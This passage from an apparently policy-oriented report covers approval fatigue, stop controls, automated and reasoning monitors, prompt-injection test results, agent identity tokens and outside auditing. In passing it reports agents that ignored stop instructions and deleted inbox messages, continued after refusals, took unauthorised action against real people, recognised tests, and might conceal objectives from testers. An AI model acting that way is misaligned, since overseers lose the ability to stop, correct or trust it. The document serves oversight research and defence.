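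The comparison with the other groups is not fully randomized, because Yan recruited some of the third group separately after the random assignment. People who had just written rules may have approved more because they felt that the rules already protected them, but Yan did not test this explanation. The "never" rules blocked all 31 cases of overreach that they covered.

Even a "never" rule works only if the software correctly identifies the tools the rule covers. Yan separately tested a language model that sorted tools into categories from their descriptions. In a simulation, the model failed to block 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have covered. The participants' results do not include this error, because Yan had fixed the categories by hand.

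Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, gives reason to expect some of this. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) cite Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who described how people misuse automation when they misjudge how far to trust it. They also cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who found that people may accept an AI's recommendation when checking it would take more effort than relying on it. An approval prompt creates this choice because a person can click "allow" in a second but would have to phone a supplier to find out whether it has really changed banks.

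Policies that require human oversight can therefore provide less protection than they appear to. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight expected of them, and that requiring it can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. If the invoice company's only safeguard is a clerk who approves 97% of requests, the company can blame the clerk for bad actions but may not prevent many of them.

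### The case for a few well-placed checks

People respond poorly to constant prompts but may do better at other kinds of review. The same Claude Code users who reject 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design rather than because they have spotted a danger, but the higher rate suggests that they do think about larger decisions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

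An invoice agent that handles 500 invoices a day, with five tool calls for each, would produce 2,500 prompts a day if it asked for approval before every call. If it asked only before changing bank details, it might produce two or three, which would leave the approver time to phone each supplier. The phone call matters because an approver who only looked at the emailed invoice would not see the hidden instruction. A useful check needs information that the attacker does not control, such as the supplier's phone number from an old contract.

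Shi and DiFranzo argue that checks should come before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, since checking after a payment or a sent message is too late. Salerno and colleagues add that prompts should show whether and how the user can undo the action. Deleting a file that has a backup matters much less than deleting the only copy, but the prompts for the two may look almost the same.

Developers publish little about where they place such checks. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers. Of the 63, 37 clearly showed a record of the agent's actions, but only 6 clearly showed where checks were placed, and only 2 clearly showed how to recover from a bad action. They picked documents rich in technical detail, so these counts might be lower in a typical sample. As with the AI Agent Index, some companies may have controls they have not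 described.

Checks in the middle of a task can also save time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise existing agents. When the result was wrong, most went back through the history to find the first error, corrected it, and had the agent redo everything after it. If an agent makes a mistake at step 4 of 30, it has to repeat 27 steps if the user checks only at the end, but 7 if the user checks at step 10. Because each check also takes time, Zhou and colleagues built a model to find the spacing that minimizes expected total time.

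They then tested the model with 48 participants, each of whom also tried a version with a single check at the end. Tasks took 13.54% less time with the intermediate checks, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. This shows that a modest number of checks can be practical, but the study didn't measure how much harm they prevented. The spacing that saves the most time may also be wrong for security. A check on a bank transfer has to come just before the transfer, even if the last check was only one step earlier.

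Most of the test evidence on human approval of every action is therefore unfavourable. Support for checking only a few irreversible actions still rests mainly on argument, along with the indirect evidence from rejected plans. Researchers could test the idea by repeating Anthropic's experiment with one dangerous command among five clearly explained prompts instead of dozens of technical ones. Until someone does, requiring approval for changes of bank details is a sensible precaution because it takes so little effort, but the company should not assume that it will catch every fraud.

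### What it takes to stop an agent

An agent may not obey an instruction to stop, because a chat message is just more text for the model to process. Yan cites a case in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. A reliable stop control has to act on the software that runs the agent and makes its tool calls.

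Someone also has to be able to reach the stop control. Staufer and colleagues' survey found that users of two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use, could not easily intervene between sending a request and receiving the result. Some business platforms offered only a switch that stops every agent at once, or required the company to withdraw the agent from service. Such a switch works, but an employee who suspects a problem with one invoice may hesitate to stop all the company's agents.

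Stopping the model may leave its credentials valid. Payments could continue if another program holds a copy of the payment key, or if the agent restarts when the next email arrives. Revoking the credential is more reliable because the bank or database then refuses requests that use it, whatever the agent does. But some services check a credential only when a session begins, so the company needs to know whether revoking a key also ends open sessions.

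An agent may also have delegated parts of its task to other agents. Stopping the agent the user can see may not stop the others, especially if they run on another company's computers. The deployer needs a list of every agent started for the task and a way to stop each one. This list is hard to compile afterwards if the logs do not record which agent delegated what.

Stopping an agent can leave work half-finished. Suppose the agent has sent a payment but not yet marked the invoice as paid. If an employee stops it then and restarts it an hour later, it may pay the same invoice again. Feng and colleagues ask whether a stopped agent should abort at once, finish the current step, or reverse what it has just done. The answer depends on the step. An agent that is copying a file can usually stop immediately, but one that is halfway through moving money between two accounts should complete the transfer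 or cancel it. In the invoice example, a unique reference number on each payment would let the bank refuse a duplicate.

Even a stop switch that works perfectly is too slow to prevent some harm. Nobody could have pressed it in the two seconds between the change of bank details and the €4,800 payment. The switch would be useful if the agent began paying every supplier into the wrong account. At 500 invoices over an eight-hour day, the agent makes about one payment a minute, so an employee who noticed after ten minutes could prevent almost all of the loss.

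Software can also stop an agent without waiting for a person to notice a problem. When Claude Code's monitor has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and a person takes over the decisions. If it is running where nobody can answer, the program ends. Anthropic describes this as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. Refusing a single action is weaker than stopping the agent, because the agent may look for another way to finish the task. After one programmer refused several requests, the agent carried on without asking, and the programmer could not tell whether it was still staying within the limits. The researchers recommend separate controls for "do not do this" and "do not pursue this approach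 at all".

Products on the market are evidence that pause and stop buttons are feasible. For a complete stop, which also covers credentials, other agents and unfinished work, these surveys offer arguments but no evidence. Neither Staufer and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues tested whether the controls they found halt an agent cleanly. A company could test its own controls by pressing stop at random moments in a few hundred practice tasks, then counting how many tool calls still went through and how many records were left inconsistent. It could repeat the test with a revoked key.

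### Why most alarms are false

An automatic monitor checks an agent's actions without waiting for a person. It may be a simple rule, such as a payment limit, or a second AI model that judges each tool call. A monitor that runs before an action can block it, while one that runs afterwards can only raise an alarm.

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor mostly raises false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and one of them is harmful. The monitor detects 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1.2% of harmless ones, the false alarm rate of the logging tool Aegis in its developers' test. On an average day, it catches 0.9 harmful actions and raises about 120 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

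The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of actions that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. In this example p is 0.0001, and the result is 0.7%. If there were one harmful action a month, staff would handle about 4,000 false alarms for each harmful action caught. People who receive that many are likely to start dismissing alarms, which is another form of approval fatigue.

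The company can improve the odds by checking only the actions that could do serious damage. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 actions, including the harmful one, change bank details or send money to a new account. The table shows the effect for the monitor above and for one with the rates Anthropic reported for Claude Code's monitor (83% detection and 0.4% false alarms).

| Monitor | Actions checked per day | False alarms | Real catches | Share of alarms that are real |
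|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 1.2% false alarms | 10,000 | 120 | 0.90 | 0.7% |
| 90% detection, 1.2% false alarms | 200 | 2.4 | 0.90 | 27% |
| 83% detection, 0.4% false alarms | 10,000 | 40 | 0.83 | 2% |
| 83% detection, 0.4% false alarms | 200 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 51% |

With the narrower scope, a person could investigate every alarm properly. But the calculation optimistically assumes that the false alarm rate stays the same. A legitimate change of bank details looks more like fraud than a routine lookup does, so the monitor will probably flag a larger share of the 200 by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 10% of them, there would be about 20 false alarms a day and only 4% of alarms would be real. The company would also miss any harm among the 9,800 actions it no longer checks, so it has to choose the 200 well.

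### How well monitors perform

Claude Code's auto mode narrows the scope in this way. Anthropic made it the default for most individual and small-team plans in August 2026. It lets the agent read files and edit those in its own project without a check, since a programmer can usually undo such edits. A language model reviews riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action.

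The review has two stages. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check re-examines whatever the first flags. Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the harmful actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, a trade-off Anthropic accepted in order to interrupt users far less often. Because the 17% comes from only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

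A false alarm is less disruptive here than it would be if every alarm went to a person, because the agent receives the refusal and usually finds a safer way to continue. A false alarm rate of 0.4% is therefore tolerable even in long tasks.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89.0%), while the testers blocked 143. Testers refused only 6 commands that auto mode allowed. For that kind of prompt, requiring human approval as well as the monitor's would have raised the share blocked only slightly, to 89.6%.

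Anthropic also commissioned outside tests from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the monitor, the miss rate across all of them fell from 12% to 7%. The changes also helped with attacks Anthropic had never seen, and the improved monitor caught about half of those that the earlier version had missed.

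Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence that the monitor helps, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that monitoring helps. When the model had full access and no review, 19.03% of attacks succeeded, compared with 5.83% when OpenAI's own automatic review was on. OpenAI has since released a newer version of that review.

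Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they do not give the rate of harm in all sessions. Another AI model graded the severity.

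Tests therefore provide good evidence for monitors that check coding agents' actions, but the evidence from real use is only suggestive. Most of the evidence comes from a company that sells a coding agent, although outsiders ran some of the tests. It may not apply to the invoice agent, whose harmful actions look much more like ordinary work than an attempt to wipe a server does. Anthropic itself still advises people to review high-stakes changes to the systems their business runs on.

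### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. A monitor that reads this text might notice a harmful plan before the agent takes the first step. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach as promising, but warns that it is imperfect and may be fragile. It recommends that developers consider how their decisions about new models would affect such monitoring. Reading the reasoning may reveal problems that checking the actions does not, and vice versa.

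People can also read an agent's reasoning, but they don't always do so fully. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.0% of respondents said they check the agent's reasoning or logs, but 42.1% said they sometimes cut this short or skip it because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. Automatic reading is more realistic for agents that work all day, because a model can process thousands of pages without fatigue.

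The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since found signs that monitoring is becoming less dependable. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI systems was likely to change, and AISI warned that the foundations of that oversight could erode. When AISI tested new models before release, it then tracked the properties that make agents possible to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. The accompanying AISI post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), covers monitors that review an agent's actions as well as those that read its reasoning.

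This finding is stronger evidence than the earlier warnings because it comes from repeated tests by a government body that does not sell agents. But it concerns the conditions for effective monitoring and does not show that existing monitors have stopped working. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. The test results are also harder to interpret when models identify a task as a possible test.

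AISI itself still uses monitors, alongside other safeguards. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI added real-time monitoring, tightened control of internet access and reconsidered how it designs its tests after agents in one test took unauthorised action against real people.

Some test evidence supports monitoring a model's reasoning to catch bad actions, but a detection rate measured on one model may overstate how well the same monitor would work on the next. A company using such a monitor would have to retest it whenever it changes the model. If the detection rate has fallen, the company can narrow the agent's permissions, which do not depend on the monitor, until it has a better one.

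## What is missing before strangers can verify an agent's identity and authority?

A company can limit, log and stop its own agents, but it can only accept or refuse requests from an agent sent by a supplier, a customer or a stranger. To choose sensibly, the company needs to know whose agent it is and what the agent is authorised to do. The cryptography for this exists, and websites have used the main protocols for ordinary logins for years. But no generally accepted body issues identities to agents, registers them or withdraws false ones, and many websites have little reason to honour the identities that do exist. So far, only argument supports the claim that verified identity would reduce harm from agents.

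### Three claims an outsider may need to check

Suppose that supplier 114 in the invoice case has an agent of its own, which contacts the company to report that the supplier has changed banks. The company may need to check three claims:

- The sender is an AI agent, not a person.
- It is one particular agent, the one that supplier 114 set up for its accounts.
- It acts for the supplier's finance manager, who has allowed it to change the bank details.

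Any of these can be true when the next is false. An agent may belong to a thief rather than the supplier, and the supplier's real agent may have permission only to send invoices.

A borrowed password proves none of the three. If the finance manager gives the agent their own login, the company's website can't distinguish the agent from the manager, or from a thief who stole the password. An account in the agent's own name is only slightly better, because it shows that the same party has returned but not who that party is. Many agents use an API key, a long password for software. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, notes that these keys do not prove identity, since anyone who obtains one can use it.

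These weak credentials are common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate entities with their own identity. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, and the rest let them use credentials that belong to people.

On the first claim, an honest agent can prove that it is an agent, but a lack of proof doesn't show that a visitor is a person, because an agent posing as one would offer none either. Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of the 30 agents they surveyed published stable identifiers, meaning a fixed name that the software sends with each request and the network addresses it uses. Six others sent a name like the Chrome browser's and connected from home or local addresses, so their visits looked like a person's. For 21 of the 30, they found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is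 AI.

The second claim requires a decision about what counts as the same agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes to identify instances, each with its own user, history and set of tools, because two instances of one model can behave differently and may deserve different treatment. Otsuka and colleagues add that anyone with a copy of a model can run it many times at once, and that only a link to particular hardware can enforce uniqueness. An identifier can also stay the same when the model changes. If the supplier replaces the model but keeps the old key, the company will still recognise the agent, although its behaviour may have changed completely.

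### A delegated request, step by step

The third claim is the most valuable to the company, and it needs the most machinery. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, build on two established protocols. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service limited access to another, for example when a calendar app reads flight bookings from an airline. OpenID Connect adds proof of who the person is. With their design, the change of bank details would go as follows:

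1. The finance manager logs in to an OpenID provider, a service that vouches for people to other services. The provider signs an ID token, a short digital document that identifies the manager.
2. The manager registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets an agent-ID token, which holds an identifier and, if the manager wishes, details such as the agent's known limitations.
3. The manager signs a delegation token. It contains fingerprints of the other two tokens, the permitted actions, an expiry time and an address where others can check whether the manager has revoked it.
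4. The agent sends its request to the company along with the tokens.
5. The company's software checks the signatures and fingerprints, makes sure that the delegation has neither expired nor been revoked, and compares the request with the permitted actions. If any check fails, it refuses.

The hidden instruction in the original theft would fail at step 5 because it came with no token, as long as the software that guards the supplier records, not the invoice agent, makes the check.

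A valid token does not show that the manager wants this particular change. If an attacker hijacks the supplier's agent, the agent will present real tokens with a false account number. The manager can prevent this by signing the new account number, so that the agent can deliver the change but not alter it. An extension to OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests allows permissions this specific, according to NIST. The manager then has to sign each change separately, but this is little work because a supplier changes its account number only every few years.

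Broader permissions are harder to write. The manager might tell the agent to "deal with our customers' accounts departments", which a person would understand but ordinary software cannot enforce. South and colleagues recommend limiting the resources an agent can reach, such as named files or databases, instead of describing its tasks. A language model would translate the manager's wording into precise rules, and the manager would review them. The paper leaves the reliability of that translation to future work. The manager's review may not catch errors either, since people approve most of what an agent submits to them.

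### Sub-agents, stolen tokens and revocation

The supplier's agent may hand part of the work to a second agent, which should get a narrower token. Otsuka and colleagues call this scope attenuation. If S₀ is the set of actions the manager permitted, S₁ the set in the first agent's token and S₂ the set in the second agent's, then:

S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀

The company needs to check the whole chain back to the manager, because the last token alone cannot show that the first agent had the right to issue it. OAuth 2.0 handles one step of delegation well, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a longer chain.

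Even a correct delegation chain does not limit total spending. Suppose an agent with a spending limit of €5,000 gives ten sub-agents a limit of €5,000 each. No sub-agent has a higher limit than the agent, yet together they could spend €50,000. To prevent this, the service that takes the payments has to count everything spent under the original permission. If the sub-agents use several services, those services have to share the count.

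Tokens can also be stolen. Many are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. NIST recommends tying a token to a secret key, so that the agent has to prove with each request that it holds the key. A thief who copies only the token from a log file then cannot use it, although one who takes over the agent's computer may get both the token and the key.

Revoking a stolen token limits the damage only if services check for revocation. If they check at every request, work stops whenever the provider is unreachable. A service that skips the check will accept a stolen token until it expires. At one payment a minute, a thief could make about 60 payments with a token that has an hour left but only 5 with one that has five minutes left. Short-lived tokens therefore limit the damage even when services don't check, but an agent using five-minute tokens instead of hour-long ones has to obtain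 12 an hour rather than one.

### What signed web requests prove

ChatGPT Agent already signs its web requests under a standard called RFC 9421, though no other surveyed agent does. OpenAI publishes the key for checking the signatures, so a website can confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent instead of relying on a name, such as Chrome's, that is easy to copy.

The signature still does not identify the user or show what the user allowed. If an agent orders 40 concert tickets, the website can confirm that OpenAI's product placed the order, but not whether the customer asked for 4.

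| What the agent presents | Is it an agent? | Which agent? | For whom, and within what limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's password | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| A shared API key | Not shown | Not shown | Shows only whose key it is |
| A name sent with each request | Claimed, easy to fake | Claimed, easy to fake | Not shown |
| A signed web request | Shown, if the key is used only for agents | Shows the product, not the instance | Not shown |
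| ID, agent-ID and delegation tokens | Shown, if the registration is honest | Shown, unless someone copies the key | Shown, if the company knows the person who signed |

The last condition in the table matters because South and colleagues allow the person's identity to rest on something as simple as an email account. A thief could open an account with a reputable provider in the name of supplier 114's finance department, log in and sign a valid delegation token. Every check in step 5 would succeed unless the company already knew which login belonged to the real supplier.

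### How far the standards have come

Otsuka and colleagues graded ten standards, regulations and guidelines on how well they serve agents. They judged only one entry ready for use, the related standards WIMSE and SPIFFE, which give each running program a short-lived certificate. A company can use these certificates to tell its own programs apart, but they don't show what a program will do or is allowed to do. SAML, an older standard for company logins, failed because it was designed for a person using a browser. The grades are the researchers' judgments, not test results, but they fit the general pattern that proving identity is easier than proving authority.

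The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on both. Its *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) fills a gap in signed requests by specifying where an operator publishes its keys and how a request points to them. A working group took up the draft on 1 September 2026, according to its document history. In the same month, another group replaced *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a proposal by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), with its own draft. The proposal mainly explains how to use existing standards for agents and where those standards fall short. Both documents are still drafts.

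The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published the white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in 2025. In comments to NIST the following March, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a mismatch between what people expect of identity systems for agents and what organisations have put in place. Otsuka and colleagues doubt the foundation's proposal to ask a person for consent through a separate channel, because agents can make requests faster than people can answer them.

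In February 2026, NIST began by asking basic questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, such as how a company might identify its agents and what information an identifier needs. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's August post, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) followed on 27 October. It is the second blog post in a series on agent identity, not a standard that a company could be certified against.

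NIST's project also leaves out the hardest case, which is agents that belong to strangers. *Shaping the future of AI security*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that the project does not aim to identify or manage external agents from untrusted sources, though later stages may. In August, NIST described consumers' agents as the greater challenge because a business has little or no control over their identities. It also said that work by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group, on binding an agent's credentials to its user was at an early stage. Large institutions have not solved the easier problem of identifying agents internally either. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the same month that the government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing agents' identities, as PYMNTS reported in *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

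Card networks may get further sooner, at least for shopping. Visa and Mastercard both announced schemes in 2025 that let a shop recognise approved agents. Unlike the standards bodies, they already have contracts with banks, which have contracts with shops and cardholders, and they have rules about who bears the loss when a customer disputes a payment. But a card network has no reason to vouch for an agent that wants to change a supplier's bank details or book a medical appointment. Even in payments, the technical work continues. The agenda of a July session at the IETF (2026) included a talk on gaps found in using KYAPay, a payment scheme for agents.

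### What the web's certificate authorities had to learn

Web browsers already verify one aspect of a stranger's identity. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate showing that the site controls the bank's web address. Much of this system consists of institutions. Certificate authorities issue the certificates after a check, and browser makers decide which authorities to trust.

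| Task | Website certificates | AI agents in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing identities | Authorities that follow common rules and undergo audits | Any developer or login provider, with no common rules |
| Keeping a register | Public logs of certificates | No generally accepted register |
| Withdrawing bad identities | The authority revokes a certificate, and browser makers can drop an authority | Each issuer revokes its own, and nobody can drop a bad issuer everywhere |
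| Paying for a false credential | Authorities usually limit their liability by contract | Unsettled |
| Getting others to honour them | Browsers warn about sites without a certificate | Each website decides for itself |

Failures prompted much of what is in the left-hand column. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google that someone used to spy on Gmail users in Iran. DigiNotar had found the break-in weeks before it became public but did not disclose it. Browser makers stopped trusting its certificates, and the company was bankrupt within a month. Google's customers had never chosen DigiNotar, but at the time any trusted authority could issue a certificate for any website without the owner finding out, so every site's security depended on the least careful authority.

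The remedy was a set of public logs, built on a tamper-evident tree like the one Crosby and Wallach described for audit logs. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. A similar log of agent credentials would let supplier 114 discover that someone had registered an agent in its name. But it would also reveal which companies use which agents, and many companies would rather keep that private.

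Dropping a certificate authority is harder when many sites depend on it. Symantec, one of the largest, repeatedly issued certificates improperly. Browser makers took more than a year to phase out its certificates, because an immediate ban would have cut people off from many honest websites. Nearly all the surveyed agents run on models from three companies. If one of those companies also became the main issuer of agent identities, websites would find it just as hard to stop accepting the identities it issued.

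Revocation worked badly too. Browsers often accepted a certificate when they could not check whether it had been revoked, so an attacker who blocked the check could keep using a revoked certificate. In 2025, after two decades of longer lifetimes, certificate authorities and browser makers agreed to cut the maximum life of a certificate in stages from 398 days to 47. Designers of agent tokens can use short lifetimes from the start.

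Web certificates succeeded partly because they prove so little. An authority can check automatically that an applicant controls a web address, without finding out whether the applicant is honest. Attempts to certify legal identity went less well. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc. in Kentucky and obtained a certificate in that name. The certificate was accurate but misleading, because a large payments company is also called Stripe. Certifying delegation to an agent is harder still, because the issuer would have to establish both that the company is the right supplier 114 and that the person who signed may act for it.

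Liability for an issuer's mistakes is a narrower question than liability for an agent's harm in general, and EU law offers a starting point. It makes providers of electronic signatures and similar services liable for damage they cause intentionally or through negligence, and it presumes that the most strictly supervised providers are at fault unless they prove otherwise. A comparable rule for agent identities would give issuers a reason to check carefully. But it would also raise the price of an identity, and an issuer that goes bankrupt, as DigiNotar did, can compensate few people even if it is liable.

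### Why would a website honour an agent's identity?

Checking a signature takes a website little effort, but so does refusing every agent. If a shop blocks agents that identify themselves but admits visitors that look human, developers have an incentive to disguise their agents, because one that imitates Chrome can complete the purchase. According to Staufer and colleagues, the firm behind Browser Use advertises that its agent gets past systems that block bots and browses "like a human".

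Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching something for a user works just like a human assistant, so rules written for automated crawlers should not apply to it. This argument has some merit, since a shop does not ask customers whether they or their secretary placed an order. But an agent, unlike a secretary, can place ten thousand orders in an hour or follow an instruction hidden in a product review, so a shop has good reason to want to know whether an assistant is human or software.

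Honest identification will probably spread only where it brings an advantage. A shop could let identified agents make more requests, skip CAPTCHAs or use stored payment details. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests a stricter approach, which is to warn other parties about agents that lack certain safeguards, as browsers warn about insecure websites. The browser warnings worked because a few browser makers could show them to almost everyone at once. The paper acknowledges that agent identifiers are useful only if others recognise them, whereas a way to undo an agent's actions helps even a company that adopts it alone. A company with a small budget should therefore probably build a way to undo actions first.

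### Privacy and gatekeepers

Identifiers could be used for surveillance. If an agent presents the same credential everywhere, websites can combine their records into a history of its user's purchases, reading and medical questions. The OpenID provider may learn even more, because services check tokens with it. South and colleagues recognise this risk of central logging in the protocols they build on.

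*Infrastructure for AI Agents* argues that linking an agent to a person does not require making the person's name public. Other drivers can see a car's licence plate, but only certain authorities can look up the owner. Similarly, a trusted intermediary could hold the name of the person behind an agent and reveal it only when, for example, a court needs it. South and colleagues discuss verifiable credentials, which are signed documents that let a user disclose just one fact, such as being over 18. *HTTP Signature-Key Header* (Hardt and Meunier, 2026) offers options ranging from a pseudonymous key, which shows only that the same party has returned, to a chain of certificates that leads to a known organisation.

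These answers protect users well against websites that collect too much, but less well against whoever holds the names. An intermediary that can unmask every user attracts thieves, and a government can order it to hand over its records. The best protection is to ask for less identifying information. An agent that reads a public timetable needs no identity, and one that books a seat needs only a valid payment. Legal identity is worth demanding for actions such as changing bank details, where an anonymous request wouldn't make sense even from a person.

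The second objection is that a few companies would decide whose agents may use the web. Meunier and Major (2026) list Cloudflare and Google as their employers in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, an earlier version of the IETF draft on signed requests. Cloudflare filters traffic for many websites, and Google makes the most popular browser and its own agents. Otsuka and colleagues list a "two-tiered web" among the risks of the OpenID Foundation's approach.

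The design gives neither company a veto. Any operator can create a key and publish it on its own website without asking permission. A related draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would set up a public registry of the terms that may appear in an agent's description, not a list of approved agents. But a key is useful only if websites accept it, and most small websites will leave that choice to the company that filters their traffic. A new developer could then hold a valid key that few websites accept. Technical standards cannot prevent this, but it would help to publish the criteria for acceptance, provide a right to appeal, and let each website override the filtering company's decisions. These protections need no new cryptography, but someone must have the power to require them.

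### When agents cross organisational boundaries

How much of this a company needs depends on whom its agents deal with. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, identifies who can act on each risk. It finds that the deploying company is less able to apply controls itself at each successive tier: a single organisation, several organisations under agreed rules, and the open internet.

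When agents work within one company, that company issues their credentials, keeps the register and settles disputes. It can give each agent its own short-lived certificate using standards that already work, and revoke it as soon as something looks wrong. The main obstacle is the habit of giving agents whatever password is available.

At the second tier, which the framework calls federated governance, the company and supplier 114 could exchange public keys when they sign their contract, confirm them by phone, and agree who may authorise a change of bank details and who bears the loss if a key is stolen. These steps would settle every question in the certificate table for the two parties without a global institution. Pairwise agreements become laborious as the group grows, since ten organisations need 45 of them and a thousand need 499,500. An industry body or marketplace can replace these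 with one rulebook and one register, which makes this tier the most promising place to test agent identity at a useful scale.

The framework lists agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that its controls need in open environments. It also describes gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions are in a position to close. One option it discusses is to restrict what agents may do in open environments. The invoice company, for example, would accept an invoice from any agent, since a person or a payment rule will check it later, but would refuse a change of bank details from an agent whose key it does not know. The supplier's finance manager would have to phone to make that change.

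## What would dependable testing and auditing by outsiders require?

Supplier 114's agent may have a valid identity and still be easy to trick. To find out how it behaves, the company has to take the supplier's word or rely on an independent examiner. Outsiders can measure many properties of an agent well, such as how often it follows planted instructions, but a clean test result is much weaker evidence that a capable model has no hidden objective. There is strong field evidence that auditors report more honestly when the companies they audit neither choose nor pay them, but it comes from factories in India.

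### Testing, auditing and certifying

A test runs the agent and records what it does. An audit checks whether an organisation has and uses the controls it claims to have. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that an agent or organisation meets a written standard.

| Method | A question about the invoice agent | What a good result shows | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
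| Test | How often does it obey an instruction hidden in an invoice? | Its failure rate on cases like the ones tested | A new model, prompt, tool or permission |
| Audit | Does a person really approve every change of bank details? | The control worked in the period examined | New procedures, or staff who stop following the old ones |
| Certification | Does the company meet every requirement of a given standard? | It met them on the date of the assessment | Any change that breaks a requirement |

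If the agent handles 1,000 test invoices without an error, its true error rate on similar invoices is probably below 0.3%. At 500 invoices a day, that could still mean one or two errors a day. The 0.3% limit also doesn't cover attacks, because attackers look for invoices unlike the ones in the test.

A test result applies only to the configuration of model, instructions, tools and permissions that was tested. Ten optional tools can be combined in 1,024 ways, and nobody will test them all. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, point out that the system tested may be a model alone or an agent that includes its own software and guardrails. A good result for the model is therefore only partial evidence about an invoice agent built on it.

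The owner of an AI application may not know when the system has changed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. In aviation or nuclear power, such an argument stays largely stable until the next design change or certification cycle. But many AI applications run on another company's model, which that company may update without notice, so the owner cannot assume that the certified system is still the one in use.

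A useful certificate would therefore name the configuration it covers and list the changes that end its validity. Rewording the agent's reminders to suppliers might require only a quick automatic retest, whereas giving it permission to edit bank details should require a full one. An audit can stay useful for longer because it can cover how the company handles changes. For example, the auditor could pick ten changes from the past year and ask for the test results from before each one went live, if the company kept them.

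Organisations can already get certified under ISO 42001, an international standard that sets requirements for how they manage AI. A certified company has procedures for assessing risks and correcting problems, but the certificate does not show how often its invoice agent follows hidden instructions.

### Can a test rule out a hidden objective?

Some laws and official guidelines now ask for evidence about properties that are hard to observe. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, May 2026), a position paper, lists three: the absence of hidden objectives (goals that a model pursues without revealing them), resistance to the early stages of a loss of control, and limits on catastrophic capabilities.

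They argue that a behavioural test records only what a model does during the test. A model that conceals an objective throughout testing therefore produces the same record as a model that never had that objective, and testers cannot tell from the record which of the two they have examined, however many tests they run.

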